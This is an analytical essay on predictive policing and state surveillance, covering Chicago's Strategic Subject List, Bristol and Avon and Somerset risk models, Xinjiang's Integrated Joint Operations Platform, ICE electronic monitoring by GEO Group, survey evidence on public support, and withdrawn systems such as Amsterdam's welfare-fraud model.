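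Someone with one of the highest scores in a city may be more dangerous, or in more danger, than someone with a ten-year-old conviction. The score is still a weaker ground for suspicion in the sense that it depends less on what the person has done. An arrest is weaker ground than a conviction, and knowing someone who got into trouble is weaker still. Officials in Chicago, Bristol and Xinjiang have used arrests and associations to pick people out, and in Bristol and Xinjiang they have also used records that have nothing to do with crime.

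### Chicago: from 426 people to 398,684

The Chicago Police Department issued its first Strategic Subject List on March 26, 2013, with 426 names. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation evaluation, describes how researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology produced the scores behind the list. For each subject, their model counted the people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. It also counted victims who had been arrested with someone the subject had been arrested with. The model used links from the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight.

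The model scored only people with an arrest record, and it based the score on whom they had been arrested with, not on their own offences. It predicted who would be killed rather than who would kill someone. Police headquarters reviewed the results, adding and removing names using its own intelligence, so the 426 were not simply the people with the highest scores.

The commanders of the city's 22 police districts received the names without specific guidance on what to do about them. Most told their officers to make more contact with the people listed. The RAND team watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their areas, and more than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list.

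Choosing people for the list at random would have made its effects easier to measure, but the department refused. However, headquarters had left out some people whose scores were as high as those of people on the list. The RAND team built a comparison group from 17,754 people with links to homicide victims, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, race, arrests and risk score. Over the next year, being on the list made no measurable difference to someone's chance of being shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell, but they had been falling before the list came out.

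Three of the 426 people on the list died in homicides that year, a rate more than 200 times that of residents with no criminal record, so the model had identified people in unusual danger. But Chicago had 405 homicide victims that year, and the other 402 were not on the list.

People on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as the comparison group. That result rests on only nine arrests, and Saunders and colleagues could not establish when four of the nine shootings had happened. They found little sign that the list had provoked violence. Police told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, police had found a new use for a list of likely victims within a year.

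### Being scored and being acted on

By 2017 the department had scores for 398,684 people, equivalent to about one in seven Chicagoans. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that police scored everyone they had arrested in a four-year period, even if their only arrest was for a minor offence and did not lead to a conviction. The model had stopped using co-arrests by then and used a person's age, arrests, supposed gang membership and history as a victim of violence.

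Most of these people probably never noticed any effect. *Police Assign 'Heat Score' To 398,000 People To Track Violence* (Ali, 2017) quotes a police spokesman who put the highest-risk group at about 1,400. He also said that people came to the department's attention at scores of 250 or more. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017) analysed the data that the department released after a legal fight with a newspaper, and found that more than two-thirds of the people scored were above that level.

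| Group | Size | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| First list, 2013 | 426 people | Names sent to district commanders |
| Everyone scored, 2017 | 398,684 people | A score that any officer could look up |
| Scores above 250 | 287,404 people | Closer attention, according to the police |
| Highest scores | About 1,400 people | The group police considered most at risk |
| Home visits, 2013 to 2016 | Over 1,400 visits | A warning about prosecution and an offer of help |

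Police also used other information to decide whom to visit, so the similar numbers in the last two rows don't mean that they visited everyone with a top score. Posadas found no figures on how many visits resulted from a score.

Age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores, so for most people the score mainly reflected how young they were. Posadas also cites a *New York Times* analysis that found the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20% of the city's gun violence in 2016. Even somewhat less than 20% would be a remarkably large share for so small a group, but most of the violence still involved people outside it.

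Posadas counted about 133,000 people in the data as never arrested, but the inspector general found that everyone with a score had been arrested. The inspector general is probably right, because staff from that office interviewed police personnel and examined internal systems. The released data may have left out some arrests.

The spokesman told Ali that the score was "not used for enforcement" and helped police to connect people with community organisations. But the inspector general found that police rules allowed a commander to use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. People who received a home visit because of their score could also face harsher charges if police arrested them again. From March 2015, officers referred to scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The county sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's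 office also received information about scores directly.

Some of the people using the scores misunderstood them. One district commander thought about 95% of those scored were gang members or associates, but the department's own data identified only 16% as confirmed members. The scores were also out of date, because nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. People who had been shot but never arrested received no score, a serious gap in a system meant to find likely victims.

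The department shut the programme down on November 1, 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. It had received $3.8 million in grants to develop the models but had made no plan for running them without the money. In August 2019 it still didn't have its own copy of the software from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The home visits continued without the scores.

### Bristol: from helping families to scoring offenders

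Bristol's system began as a way to help families earlier. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, a June 2026 investigation by Wilding and Burgess, traces it to Gary Davies, a former senior police officer who ran family services at Bristol City Council. A school might know that a child was missing lessons, and the police might know that the same child had seen domestic abuse for the first time. Neither fact alone would bring in a social worker, but Davies thought the two together should.

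The council and Avon and Somerset Police launched the Think Family Database in 2016. It includes police intelligence, housing and mental health records, and data on teenage pregnancies and free school meals. It covers nearly half a million people, or over 90% of the city's population according to *Predictive policing*, a page by Liberty, the campaign group whose newsroom took part in the investigation. The council did not ask for consent, though it later told residents in tax letters that they could opt out. As in Chicago, far fewer people received scores than had records in the system. Wilding and Burgess put the number scored at thousands of adults and children.

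A police data scientist built a model to find children at risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have been abused, which the model used to look for similar children. Frequent absence from school or mental health concerns raised a child's score, and links to people whom the authorities considered vulnerable or likely to exploit others could also raise it. A second model, introduced in 2019, looked for children whom criminals might exploit, and its data included rent arrears and free school meals. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned in 2018 that such information can be a proxy for poverty.

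Avon and Somerset Police used similar methods to look for offenders. They built at least 23 models, including some to predict who would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. The Bristol Cable's *Cops need to come clean on predictive policing of 250,000 people* (2020) reported that the force was scoring one in six people in the region. Wilding and Burgess found that the force had designed its Offender Management App to hold data on about 300,000 people.

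### What the investigation found about accuracy

The two child exploitation models got worse when police tried to cover more children. At first, Davies says, most of the children with the highest scores were already known to social workers. The police then wanted to score children across all five council areas in their region, but the other councils had not agreed to share data. So police dropped Bristol's council data and used only their own, which included victims and perpetrators of crime but little about a child's home or school. Council staff noticed that some recent victims of sexual offences now scored lower than people who had committed burglaries. They called the models "not fit for operational use", and the council and police shut them down in May 2023, according to The Bristol Cable (2026).

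The investigators obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for the police's other models and gave them to Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision, meaning that a large share of the people they flagged did not go on to do what the model predicted. The burglary model's precision was below 10% for more than three years. The police replied that they had never deployed that model and that an automated process had kept testing it.

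The model in the Offender Management App did much better. In the latest figures, from July 2025, about three in four of the people it flagged went on to offend, although it flagged only one in three of those who did. The model may have done better partly because police score only people linked to an offence in the past two years, who offend at a much higher rate than the general population. Police may also watch flagged people more closely and so detect more of their offences.

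John Pegram, who leads a local police accountability group, struggled to learn what the app held about him. In 2017 he was arrested at an anti-fascist protest for striking an officer, apparently by accident, and a court convicted him of assault. In 2024 police refused to say whether he was in the app. Months later, after he had hired lawyers, they confirmed that he was, and they eventually told him that he had a profile but no score.

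Avon and Somerset Police say they measure each model's performance and update it or turn it off if there are problems. They are also looking for someone independent to review the models. They have an ethics group, but a spokesperson said it had never met because no model had raised potential ethical issues. In reply to a separate information request, the force wrote that it did not use "predictive policing technology". That is hard to reconcile with its 23 models, unless it thought the question was only about products bought from outside companies.

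Christine Townsend, who chairs the council's committee on children, says the council now uses prediction only to identify young people who might end up without education, work or training. She also says analytics have never replaced professional judgement. Davies goes further and says his staff neither understood nor valued the scores. But The Bristol Cable reports that social workers used them to decide which children to help first. If Davies is right, the models had little effect, good or bad. This is now hard to check because the non-profit Social Finance, in a 2023 review, could not find the models' source code or a list of their variables.

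### Xinjiang: simple rules applied to everyone

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, built by the state-owned military contractor CETC, to combine records about residents and flag people for officials to investigate. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a German security company reverse-engineered the platform's phone app. The researchers could not log in to the central system, so they learned more about what officials had to collect and check than about how the platform chose people.

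The platform tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and draws on cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries and records of electricity and petrol use. Officials also visit people at home and enter details such as height, blood type, bank account and relatives. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who have gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, have more children than the law allows, have stopped using a smartphone, or seldom use their front door. It also prompts officials to check phones for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

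Much of the system seems to work by simple rules. For example, if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, the platform prompts an official to investigate. In another example, a leaked Communist Party bulletin, *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), lists 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. Sania and colleagues conclude that rules like these, not machine-learned predictions, determined whom the authorities detained.

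The platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, and most of its rules don't mention religion or ethnicity, but the consequences have fallen mainly on Turkic Muslims.

### From a flag to a camp

Another leaked bulletin, *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), records what happened to people the platform flagged in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The platform sent local officials the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", the government's term for the camps. They detained 706 on criminal grounds, about one for every 22 sent to the camps, and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance.

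According to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019), the Chinese government told journalists that the leaked documents were "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the camps were vocational training centres. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ, the journalists' network that coordinated the reporting, that the documents matched the official templates exactly.

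A separate leak supports them. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) analyses a list of more than 2,000 people detained in Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the list. According to one woman's entry, the platform flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch rang that number, her sister answered.

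About 10% of the people on the list were detained on grounds of terrorism or extremism, but the list contains no allegation that any of them committed or planned violence. About four-fifths of them were related to someone who had been detained on such grounds or had downloaded or shared banned material. The reasons listed for other detentions include studying the Quran, travelling to another city, repeatedly turning off a phone, and being young and "untrustworthy".

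Officials as well as the platform influenced who was detained. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that local arrest quotas led officers to pick up drunkards, people who quarrelled with neighbours and people they considered lazy, and to call them extremists. Later, tired officials asked leading questions to clear cases quickly. With such quotas, the authorities would probably have detained large numbers of people even without software, but they could hardly have singled someone out for four phone calls without call records for much of the population.

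Officials also found new purposes for the data. They used the platform to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, choose model Party members, and select "politically reliable" Uyghurs for closely supervised work in distant factories. They also connected the platform to databases of second-hand car sales.

### How far similar systems reach in the rest of China

The clearest documentary evidence that another region copied the platform comes from Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia in northern China. According to a procurement document from January 2020, CETC built an Integrated Joint Operations Platform there for 281 million yuan, about $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, who are also Muslim, so the platform may have spread from one targeted population to another. But most people in Yinchuan are Han Chinese, and the document doesn't show whom the police monitor.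 Human Rights Watch calls the evidence preliminary and does not know how police use the system.

There is much more evidence that police across China have the components of such a platform. Since about 2000 the Ministry of Public Security has been connecting police databases nationwide, and in 2003 it began adopting "intelligence-led policing", an approach developed by British police. Every citizen has an identity number that many services require. Human Rights Watch says Xinjiang's systems are more intrusive than the ones police are planning and building elsewhere, but have the same basic design.

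Police elsewhere may not use these components as Xinjiang does. When Human Rights Watch published its 2019 report, no other region had forced its whole population to give DNA and other biometric data. Nothing like the Aksu list appears to have come to light from another province. A 2017 version of the phone app let officials record that a missing person "has left Xinjiang", which suggests that the platform was not connected to similar systems elsewhere, since a connected platform should already have had that information. The authorities may have connected the systems since then. Sania and colleagues include the platform among systems that are still expanding, but don't say how much of China it covers.

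Monitoring methods have also spread to Xinjiang from elsewhere in China, not only from Uyghurs to everyone else. In 2004, years before the crackdown in Xinjiang, Beijing tried out the "grid" method, which divides a city into small units for closer monitoring. Xinjiang's dense network of street-corner police stations was a method brought from Tibet, where Xinjiang's Party secretary had previously served.

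### What British police and ministers plan

The European Union has banned some predictions of individual offending, but British ministers are encouraging police to use more AI. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a body with £75 million to help the 43 police forces in England and Wales adopt AI tools. It is hosted by the College of Policing, which sets standards for the police. The college's head, Andy Marsh, was chief constable of Avon and Somerset while the force was building its models. He says the college is examining about 100 tools already in use, including some for prediction, and will test them rigorously before spreading the successful ones "like wildfire".

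Other plans focus on serious violence. A UK government report on assessing the risk of such violence by people in prison or on probation recommends new tools for the next generation of risk predictors and further research into health and education data. It also says local police could develop their own predictive tools, with some conditions. West Midlands Police told The Canary, a left-wing news site, that they had built or were building models to forecast knife crime and to estimate who would go from causing little or moderate harm to causing a lot.

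Defenders argue that these models can find likely victims in time to help them. In the BBC's *Apps cut crime in Avon and Somerset, claims police chief*, the chief says the force's software identifies vulnerable people in ways that were not possible before. Andrew Papachristos, the sociologist whose research inspired Chicago's first list, thought police had to choose between treating the people on it as offenders and treating them as potential victims. He saw more promise in a public health approach than in policing.

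How accurate a score needs to be depends on how it is used. The developers of Chicago's model say that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. At that rate, it would be easy to justify offering all 400 a counsellor or help with moving house, but much harder to justify sending police to question them repeatedly, since most would not have been involved in gun violence.

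So far, there is little evidence that scoring people leads to effective help. In Chicago's 2013 pilot, only one of the 22 districts made formal visits that offered support, so the RAND team could not tell whether the idea had failed or nobody had properly tried it. In Bristol, Social Finance found that the shared database could help child protection staff act sooner, but called the risk scores its weakest element. Saunders and colleagues cite a review that found promising reductions in violence in projects where police focused on small groups of active offenders, but police and community workers had chosen those people themselves, without an algorithm.

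## Why targeted groups come first, and why expansion follows

The claim that monitoring starts with people who have little power and then spreads to everyone rests on a causal argument with six premises:

1. Targeted groups have weaker legal protection, and often "consent" because the alternative is detention.
2. Most other people bear no cost, so they don't object.
3. Once a government has paid for equipment and databases, each extra person or use is cheap.
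4. Contractors profit from growth.
5. Crises give governments an occasion to expand.
6. People get used to being monitored.

These premises are in tension. If most people stay quiet because monitoring does not burden them, they should start objecting when it reaches them. A prediction that monitoring will reach everyone therefore depends heavily on people getting used to it, or not noticing it, before then.

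### Weak rights and forced choices

American constitutional protection against police searches depends a good deal on having private space. In a 2017 report for The Century Foundation, Gellman and Adler-Bell describe how courts gave people strong protection at home, less in their cars and very little on the street or a bus. Whether police need a warrant can depend on a fence or on how far a house is set back from the road. People in crowded flats who spend their free time in parks and on doorsteps have less protection, although no law mentions income. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin calls this a "poverty exception".

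Scholars disagree about how much the law influences whom police target. William Stuntz thought officers concentrated on poor neighbourhoods partly because searches are easier there than in rich areas, where drug sales usually happen inside homes. Slobogin thinks police go after the people they believe commit most crime, whatever the rules. Stronger rights for the poor would shift police attention elsewhere if Stuntz is right, but might change little if Slobogin is.

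Legal rights can also go unenforced for years. New York police made 4.4 million stops between 2004 and 2012. More than 80% of the people they stopped were Black or Latino, and officers found no weapon in 98.5% of their searches. A federal judge eventually ruled the stop-and-frisk programme unlawful.

Consent offers little protection when refusing means jail. Franks (2017), in *Democratic Surveillance*, points out that agreeing to reveal something to one party is not agreeing to reveal it to everyone. A prisoner who accepts a GPS tag to get out early may be content for probation staff to check his curfew without agreeing to let police compare his movements with unsolved burglaries. There seems to be little evidence on how many people would refuse a tag if refusing carried no penalty.

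Weak rights explain well who wears electronic tags, since almost all wearers are people the state could otherwise lock up. But they don't explain why monitoring would spread further. If anything, they suggest that it should stop before it reaches people with stronger rights, which is roughly where tagging has stopped. Targeted groups also don't always come first, as Aadhaar and live face recognition show.

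### Does the majority object?

Franks argues that mainstream American society tolerated and even encouraged surveillance of Black people, poor people and women for generations. Mass resistance appeared only when average and elite people became targets too, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of government spying in 2013. She borrows "interest convergence" from the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who argued that white Americans supported racial equality only as far as it served their own interests, or at least didn't conflict with them.

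This history fits the premise that people ignore monitoring while it burdens only others. But Snowden also revealed that the collection was secret and enormous, and either fact alone might have angered people. Survey experiments can separate such causes because researchers randomly assign what each respondent is told.

*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) used a survey experiment with 750 students at three universities. China's social credit systems are mostly local schemes that reward conduct officials consider trustworthy and punish other conduct, for example by restricting access to trains, loans or government jobs. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, gives the results. Some students learned that the system could punish a drunk driver,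 some that it could punish a critic of the government, some learned both and some neither. Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the critic lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 of a point, while learning about the drunk driver didn't raise it.

The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media. Of 646 state media reports on social credit, 2.8% were negative, and only one contained even a sentence about possible political repression. So approval in China is high partly because people haven't heard about the risk of repression.

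Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, tried a similar experiment in five countries in autumn 2022. They surveyed 2,462 people in Russia by telephone and 1,000 people online in each of Estonia, Germany, Turkey and the United States. Respondents heard about a state archive that would hold data on all citizens and make dealing with officials easier. The state could also combine the data with camera footage to prosecute people who "violate law and order". Some respondents then heard that a person could be banned from public transport for breaking a playground bench, while others heard that a person could be banned for joining an unauthorised protest.

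In Russia, 70.1% of people approved when they heard no example, 67.3% when they heard about the bench, and 45.9% when they heard about the protest. Approval was therefore 24 percentage points lower with the protest example than with no example. The average answer on the four-point scale fell by about 9%, which suggests that many people who changed sides moved only from mild approval to mild disapproval.

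Approval also fell clearly in Estonia, Germany and Turkey, where it had started between 66% and 75%. In the United States it started at 45.9%, and the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. But Americans aged 60 and over were more favourable when they heard that the system could punish protesters.

When Russians heard about both the vandal and the protester, 59.6% approved, 14 percentage points more than when they heard about the protester alone. Karpa and Rochlitz suggest that mentioning the vandal eased people's worry that the system was mainly for political repression. A government that wants to watch its critics may therefore gain support by also talking about ordinary criminals.

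None of these experiments tested whether support depends on who is watched. The system covered everybody, and only the example of who might be punished changed. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, surveyed 1,600 people in China and varied whether the system monitored financial or social behaviour, but did not vary who was monitored.

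The closest evidence is a European study by Ziller and Helbling, cited by Karpa and Rochlitz, which found more support for surveillance aimed at specific threats than for indiscriminate surveillance. But people may favour watching suspected terrorists because of the danger they pose, rather than because the surveillance targets someone else.

Surveys of who approves don't settle the question either. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) found the strongest approval among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. This would fit the idea that people support systems they think will punish someone else, but Kostka attributes their approval to seeing benefits and more honest dealing. Karpa and Rochlitz found that better-educated people were less supportive in Russia, Estonia, Germany and the United States.

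A simple experiment could directly test the premise that the majority stays quiet because the burden falls on others. Researchers could describe the same tracking app to three random groups, telling one that it was for people on bail, another that it was for asylum seekers and the last that it was for every resident. Without such a test, the evidence for the premise is mainly historical.

### Do people get used to it?

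Karpa and Rochlitz also tested whether Russians had grown so used to surveillance that they no longer reacted to it. Reminding respondents that the state could use the archive against protesters made a large difference to their answers, so they had not stopped reacting entirely. But a survey carried out in a single month can't show whether people accept more surveillance than they did ten years ago.

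Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed two samples of Chinese internet users (1,049 and 1,084 people), mostly under 40, in March and April 2023. Everyone read that digital surveillance helped with public safety and pandemic control. Some also read that the state used it to analyse citizens' daily lives, others that the state used it to suppress dissent, and others read both statements. The table combines the two samples.

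| Measure | Average support, from 1 to 4 | Change among people who read about both uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phone locations | about 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analysing phone use, including messages and searches | about 2.2 | −0.22 |

The extra information had a small effect. The kind of monitoring mattered much more, with a gap of over a point between street cameras and analysis of phone use. Chen and Zhan attribute this gap to intrusiveness. But street cameras are the oldest of the four measures and phone monitoring is newer, so familiarity could explain part of the gap. The experiment can't separate the effects of intrusiveness and familiarity.

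Another result hints at habituation. Reading about repression lowered support more than reading about mass monitoring did, and Chen and Zhan suggest that Chinese citizens may already be accustomed to mass monitoring. They didn't test this, which would require asking the same people the same questions for several years as new monitoring arrived. Their title includes a question about resistance, but the survey measured only opinions, and opposing phone tracking in an anonymous questionnaire is much easier than refusing it.

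### What expansion costs, and who gets paid

The premise that adding people costs little holds better for databases, where people are already on file, than for electronic tags. Each new wearer needs a device, someone to handle the alerts and often a caseworker.

Low costs per person make it possible to expand monitoring, but officials still have to want to expand it, and they don't always choose the cheap option. GEO Group's *GEO Q4 2025 Earnings Call* describes the company as supplying the SmartLINK app "at a very nominal cost". Yet the number of people ICE monitored through the app fell below 135,000 while the number on more expensive ankle tags rose, so price did not determine how monitoring grew.

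BI, which has run ICE's monitoring programme for more than 21 years, has plenty to gain. It belongs to GEO Group, a private prison operator. On September 30, 2025, GEO Group (2025) announced that BI had won the contract again, for one year from October 1 with an option for a second. In 2026, Scripps News put the contract's initial value at $1.02 billion, of which ICE had committed $228.5 million by then.

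That November, GEO Group told investors that the previous contract had started with 91,000 people and ended with 183,000. The new one set prices for 361,000 people in the first year and 465,000 in the second. The company had lowered its prices to win the contract and to make further growth cheaper for ICE. Bloomberg's *GEO Group Sees Ankle Monitor Growth in Trump Immigration Push* (2025) reports 465,000 as GEO's prediction and describes monitoring devices as the company's highest-margin business. But GEO's chairman, George Zoley, said on the call that ICE decides how many people to enrol and that he could give no definite assurance. The company left any rise in enrolment out of its 2025 forecast.

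Enrolment hardly rose. In August 2026, GEO Group reported about 184,000 participants, roughly half the number used in the first-year pricing. But ICE had moved people to more expensive devices and assigned more of them to caseworkers, bringing the number with caseworkers to about 116,000. Zoley told investors that if these changes continued, revenue and earnings would rise even with roughly stable enrolment. Scripps News reported that he also expected ICE to put ankle tags on most of the Haitians who had lost their protected status.

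Sarah Decker, a lawyer at RFK Human Rights, told Scripps News that the contractor's profit was the real reason for the ankle-tag policy. The Department of Homeland Security denies that money influenced the policy and says tags track people more accurately than the app. GEO's statements to investors don't settle the dispute, because a company would welcome a profitable policy whether or not it had helped bring it about.

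The contractor, GEO, does not appear to control the programme's size, since enrolment roughly halved after 2022 under the same company. GEO also holds about 24,000 of ICE's 68,000 detainees, so it earns money when ICE chooses detention instead of monitoring. A more defensible claim is that contractors remove practical obstacles. GEO had stocked up on GPS devices by November 2025, which probably helped ICE tag people faster.

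### Crises

Research reviewed by Karpa and Rochlitz found that Americans became more willing to give up some civil liberties for security after the September 11 attacks in 2001. A 2020 survey they cite, with more than 550,000 responses, found that terrorist attacks and epidemics can shift people's preferences, though not uniformly. Disadvantaged people may be less willing to give up rights, perhaps because they had to fight harder for them. Fear seems to increase support even among people who distrust their government.

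A sense of crisis doesn't always change what people do, however. A study of Covid contact-tracing apps in Germany, the United States and China found that a sense of crisis had only a limited effect on who used them. People who thought the apps worked accepted them despite worrying about privacy.

Officials can also use a tool introduced in a crisis for other purposes. To contain Covid, China introduced health codes, phone apps that rated people's risk of infection and controlled where they could go. Chen and Zhan describe how local officials used the codes to stop people from withdrawing money from their bank accounts and property owners from acting together to defend their rights.

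Monitoring can expand without a crisis. A bombing campaign prompted South Africa to fingerprint white people, but Danish police started using DNA against burglars because a loophole allowed it. Emergency powers also don't always last. Some governments stopped tracking phones when the pandemic eased.

### Would it have spread anyway?

A rival explanation is that monitoring spreads because it gets cheaper and many people want it. On this view, prisoners and migrants come first because they are easy to monitor, since the state already has them in custody or on file, and cameras and location tracking would have reached everyone else anyway. Falling costs fit both explanations, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

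Monitoring that began with the general public and later reached targeted groups is a better test. Credit bureaus built files on ordinary borrowers so that lenders could judge them, and data brokers later sold names and addresses from those files to investigators, including immigration officers. Phone apps collected people's locations for advertisers, and American immigration agencies then bought some of that data. Franks notes that many phone companies, social media services and search engines willingly give the government their users' data, "sometimes at a profit".

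Government agencies can also get around a legal limit by buying data. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain someone's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers concluded that the ruling didn't apply to data sold on the open market. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had used purchased location data without following the department's privacy rules.

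ICE also pays contractors to do such research. In December 2025, GEO Group announced a contract for "skip tracing", which means checking where people live by using commercial data and watching addresses in person. The contract covers people outside detention whom ICE wants to deport or whose cases are still open. GEO had told investors that there were about 7.6 million such people, about 182,000 of them in its monitoring programme. Commercial data could therefore help ICE find people who have never worn a tag or used its app. Bloomberg's *ICE Bounty Hunting Aided by Geo Group’s Surveillance Work* (2026) values the contract at $121 million over two years. The work may have started slowly, because GEO received no revenue from it in the second quarter of 2026, which the company blamed on a lapse in ICE's funding.

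These cases show that monitoring can reach most of the population before the state uses it on a targeted group. Prices and commercial demand explain why the data exist, but not who suffers when the state obtains them. An advertising company may hold the same kind of location record for a citizen and an undocumented migrant, but ICE is far more likely to use the migrant's record to make an arrest.

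The rival explanation does not account well for tags. Suppliers have had four decades to make them better and cheaper, yet governments still put them almost entirely on people they could otherwise detain. Commercial demand can spread a sensor that people want for themselves, such as a phone, but a compulsory tag needs a law or an official's order.

### The people already monitored

Warning that "everyone is next" is a way to make the majority care about monitoring. Gellman and Adler-Bell had long made such arguments and still think they are right, but came to see them as "profoundly incomplete" because the arguments obscure how unequal monitoring already is. Americans typically claim Medicare, public health insurance for older people, by filling in forms, while a poor single mother on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, may have to answer an official's questions about her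 lovers, her hygiene and her failings as a parent.

Franks worries that a movement built on the majority's fears will win protection mainly for the majority. India's Aadhaar ruling partly supports this concern. It protected bank and phone customers but not people on welfare, though it didn't protect income-tax payers either.

General arguments can still help the people who are monitored most. The judges in *S and Marper* relied on a right that belongs to everyone, but young black men probably benefited more than most from the deletions that followed, because so many of them were on the DNA database. Franks sees an opportunity in the spread of surveillance, because it now gives people who care only about their own privacy a reason to oppose it. She thinks those who have lived with the most surveillance should lead the opposition, since they understand best how surveillance works.

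The warning that monitoring will spread to everyone is a prediction, and it may be wrong. If ankle tags never reach the general public, people who opposed them only because they feared having to wear one will have no reason left to object, but the 54,000 migrants wearing ICE's tags will be no better off.

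## Where the spread was stopped or reversed

Researchers tend to study monitoring systems that grew, because those have critics, court cases and extensive records. A camera scheme that a town council rejects after one meeting may leave only a line in the minutes. The published record could therefore look like constant expansion even if most schemes had failed.

Some researchers have collected failures instead, which has the opposite flaw. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that government bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Half had already been in use. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that seemed to come before any use. Many of these covered face recognition, although police in some of those places may already have tried it through an outside company. *The Fall of an Algorithm*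 (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 algorithms that critics wanted abandoned, 24 of which had been. The researchers chose cases that were disputed and well documented, so this doesn't mean that 60% of all algorithms fail.

A fair sample would start from a list drawn up before anyone knew how the systems would turn out, such as every surveillance contract police forces signed in a given year. Researchers would follow each system for perhaps ten years and record changes in whom it monitored, for what purposes and on what grounds. They would have to include proposals that nobody built and decide what counts as one system, since dozens of American police departments bought the crime-forecasting software PredPol, and some dropped it while others kept it.

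Few governments publish a list that could help researchers count withdrawn systems, but the Netherlands does, in its Algorithm Register. *Researchworthiness*, the register's entry for a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, marks the model as out of use. But it still says the model picks out suspicious applications better than staff do, which the city's own trial contradicted. Researchers would need other sources to explain why systems were withdrawn.

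### Six systems, one of them dismantled

Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems used for surveillance or prediction. They chose systems with enough public documentation in English, from countries with different kinds of government, ranging from liberal democracies to China. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchasing, design, testing and launch to oversight and its current state. They looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left the study of features that hinder them to later research.

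| System | Use | State when the researchers looked |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Checking welfare applications | Formally dismantled |
| Lavender, Israel | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza as military targets | Reportedly out of use, not confirmed |
| Flock, United States | Reading number plates | Growing |
| Live face recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding people on watchlists | Growing |
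| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Flagging residents for investigation | Growing |
| Sfera, Moscow | Face recognition in the metro | Growing |

The withdrawal of one of the six systems disproves the claim that monitoring never retreats, but it does not show how often systems are dismantled. The researchers needed well-documented systems, which are likely to be large, controversial and still running. Even if they had drawn the six at random, the 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal rate would run from under 1% to about 64%. The systems also differ in age, and one that was growing in 2025 could still close in 2030. Sania and colleagues warn against generalising from six cases.

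### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how officials began designing Smart Check in 2019. They hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors, and to avoid another scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to look for child-benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It resigned over this in 2021.

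The model, trained on 3,400 past investigations, gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age. In its first test, the model was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Engineers then adjusted the training data to give less weight to cases where non-Western applicants had made real errors and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. This almost closed the gap on the test data.

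The city had to decide what it meant by fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the model before the adjustment:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it had flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

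The model was biased against foreigners by the first measure, which the city chose, and against Dutch citizens by the second. If one group actually makes errors more often than another, narrowing one of these gaps will usually widen the other.

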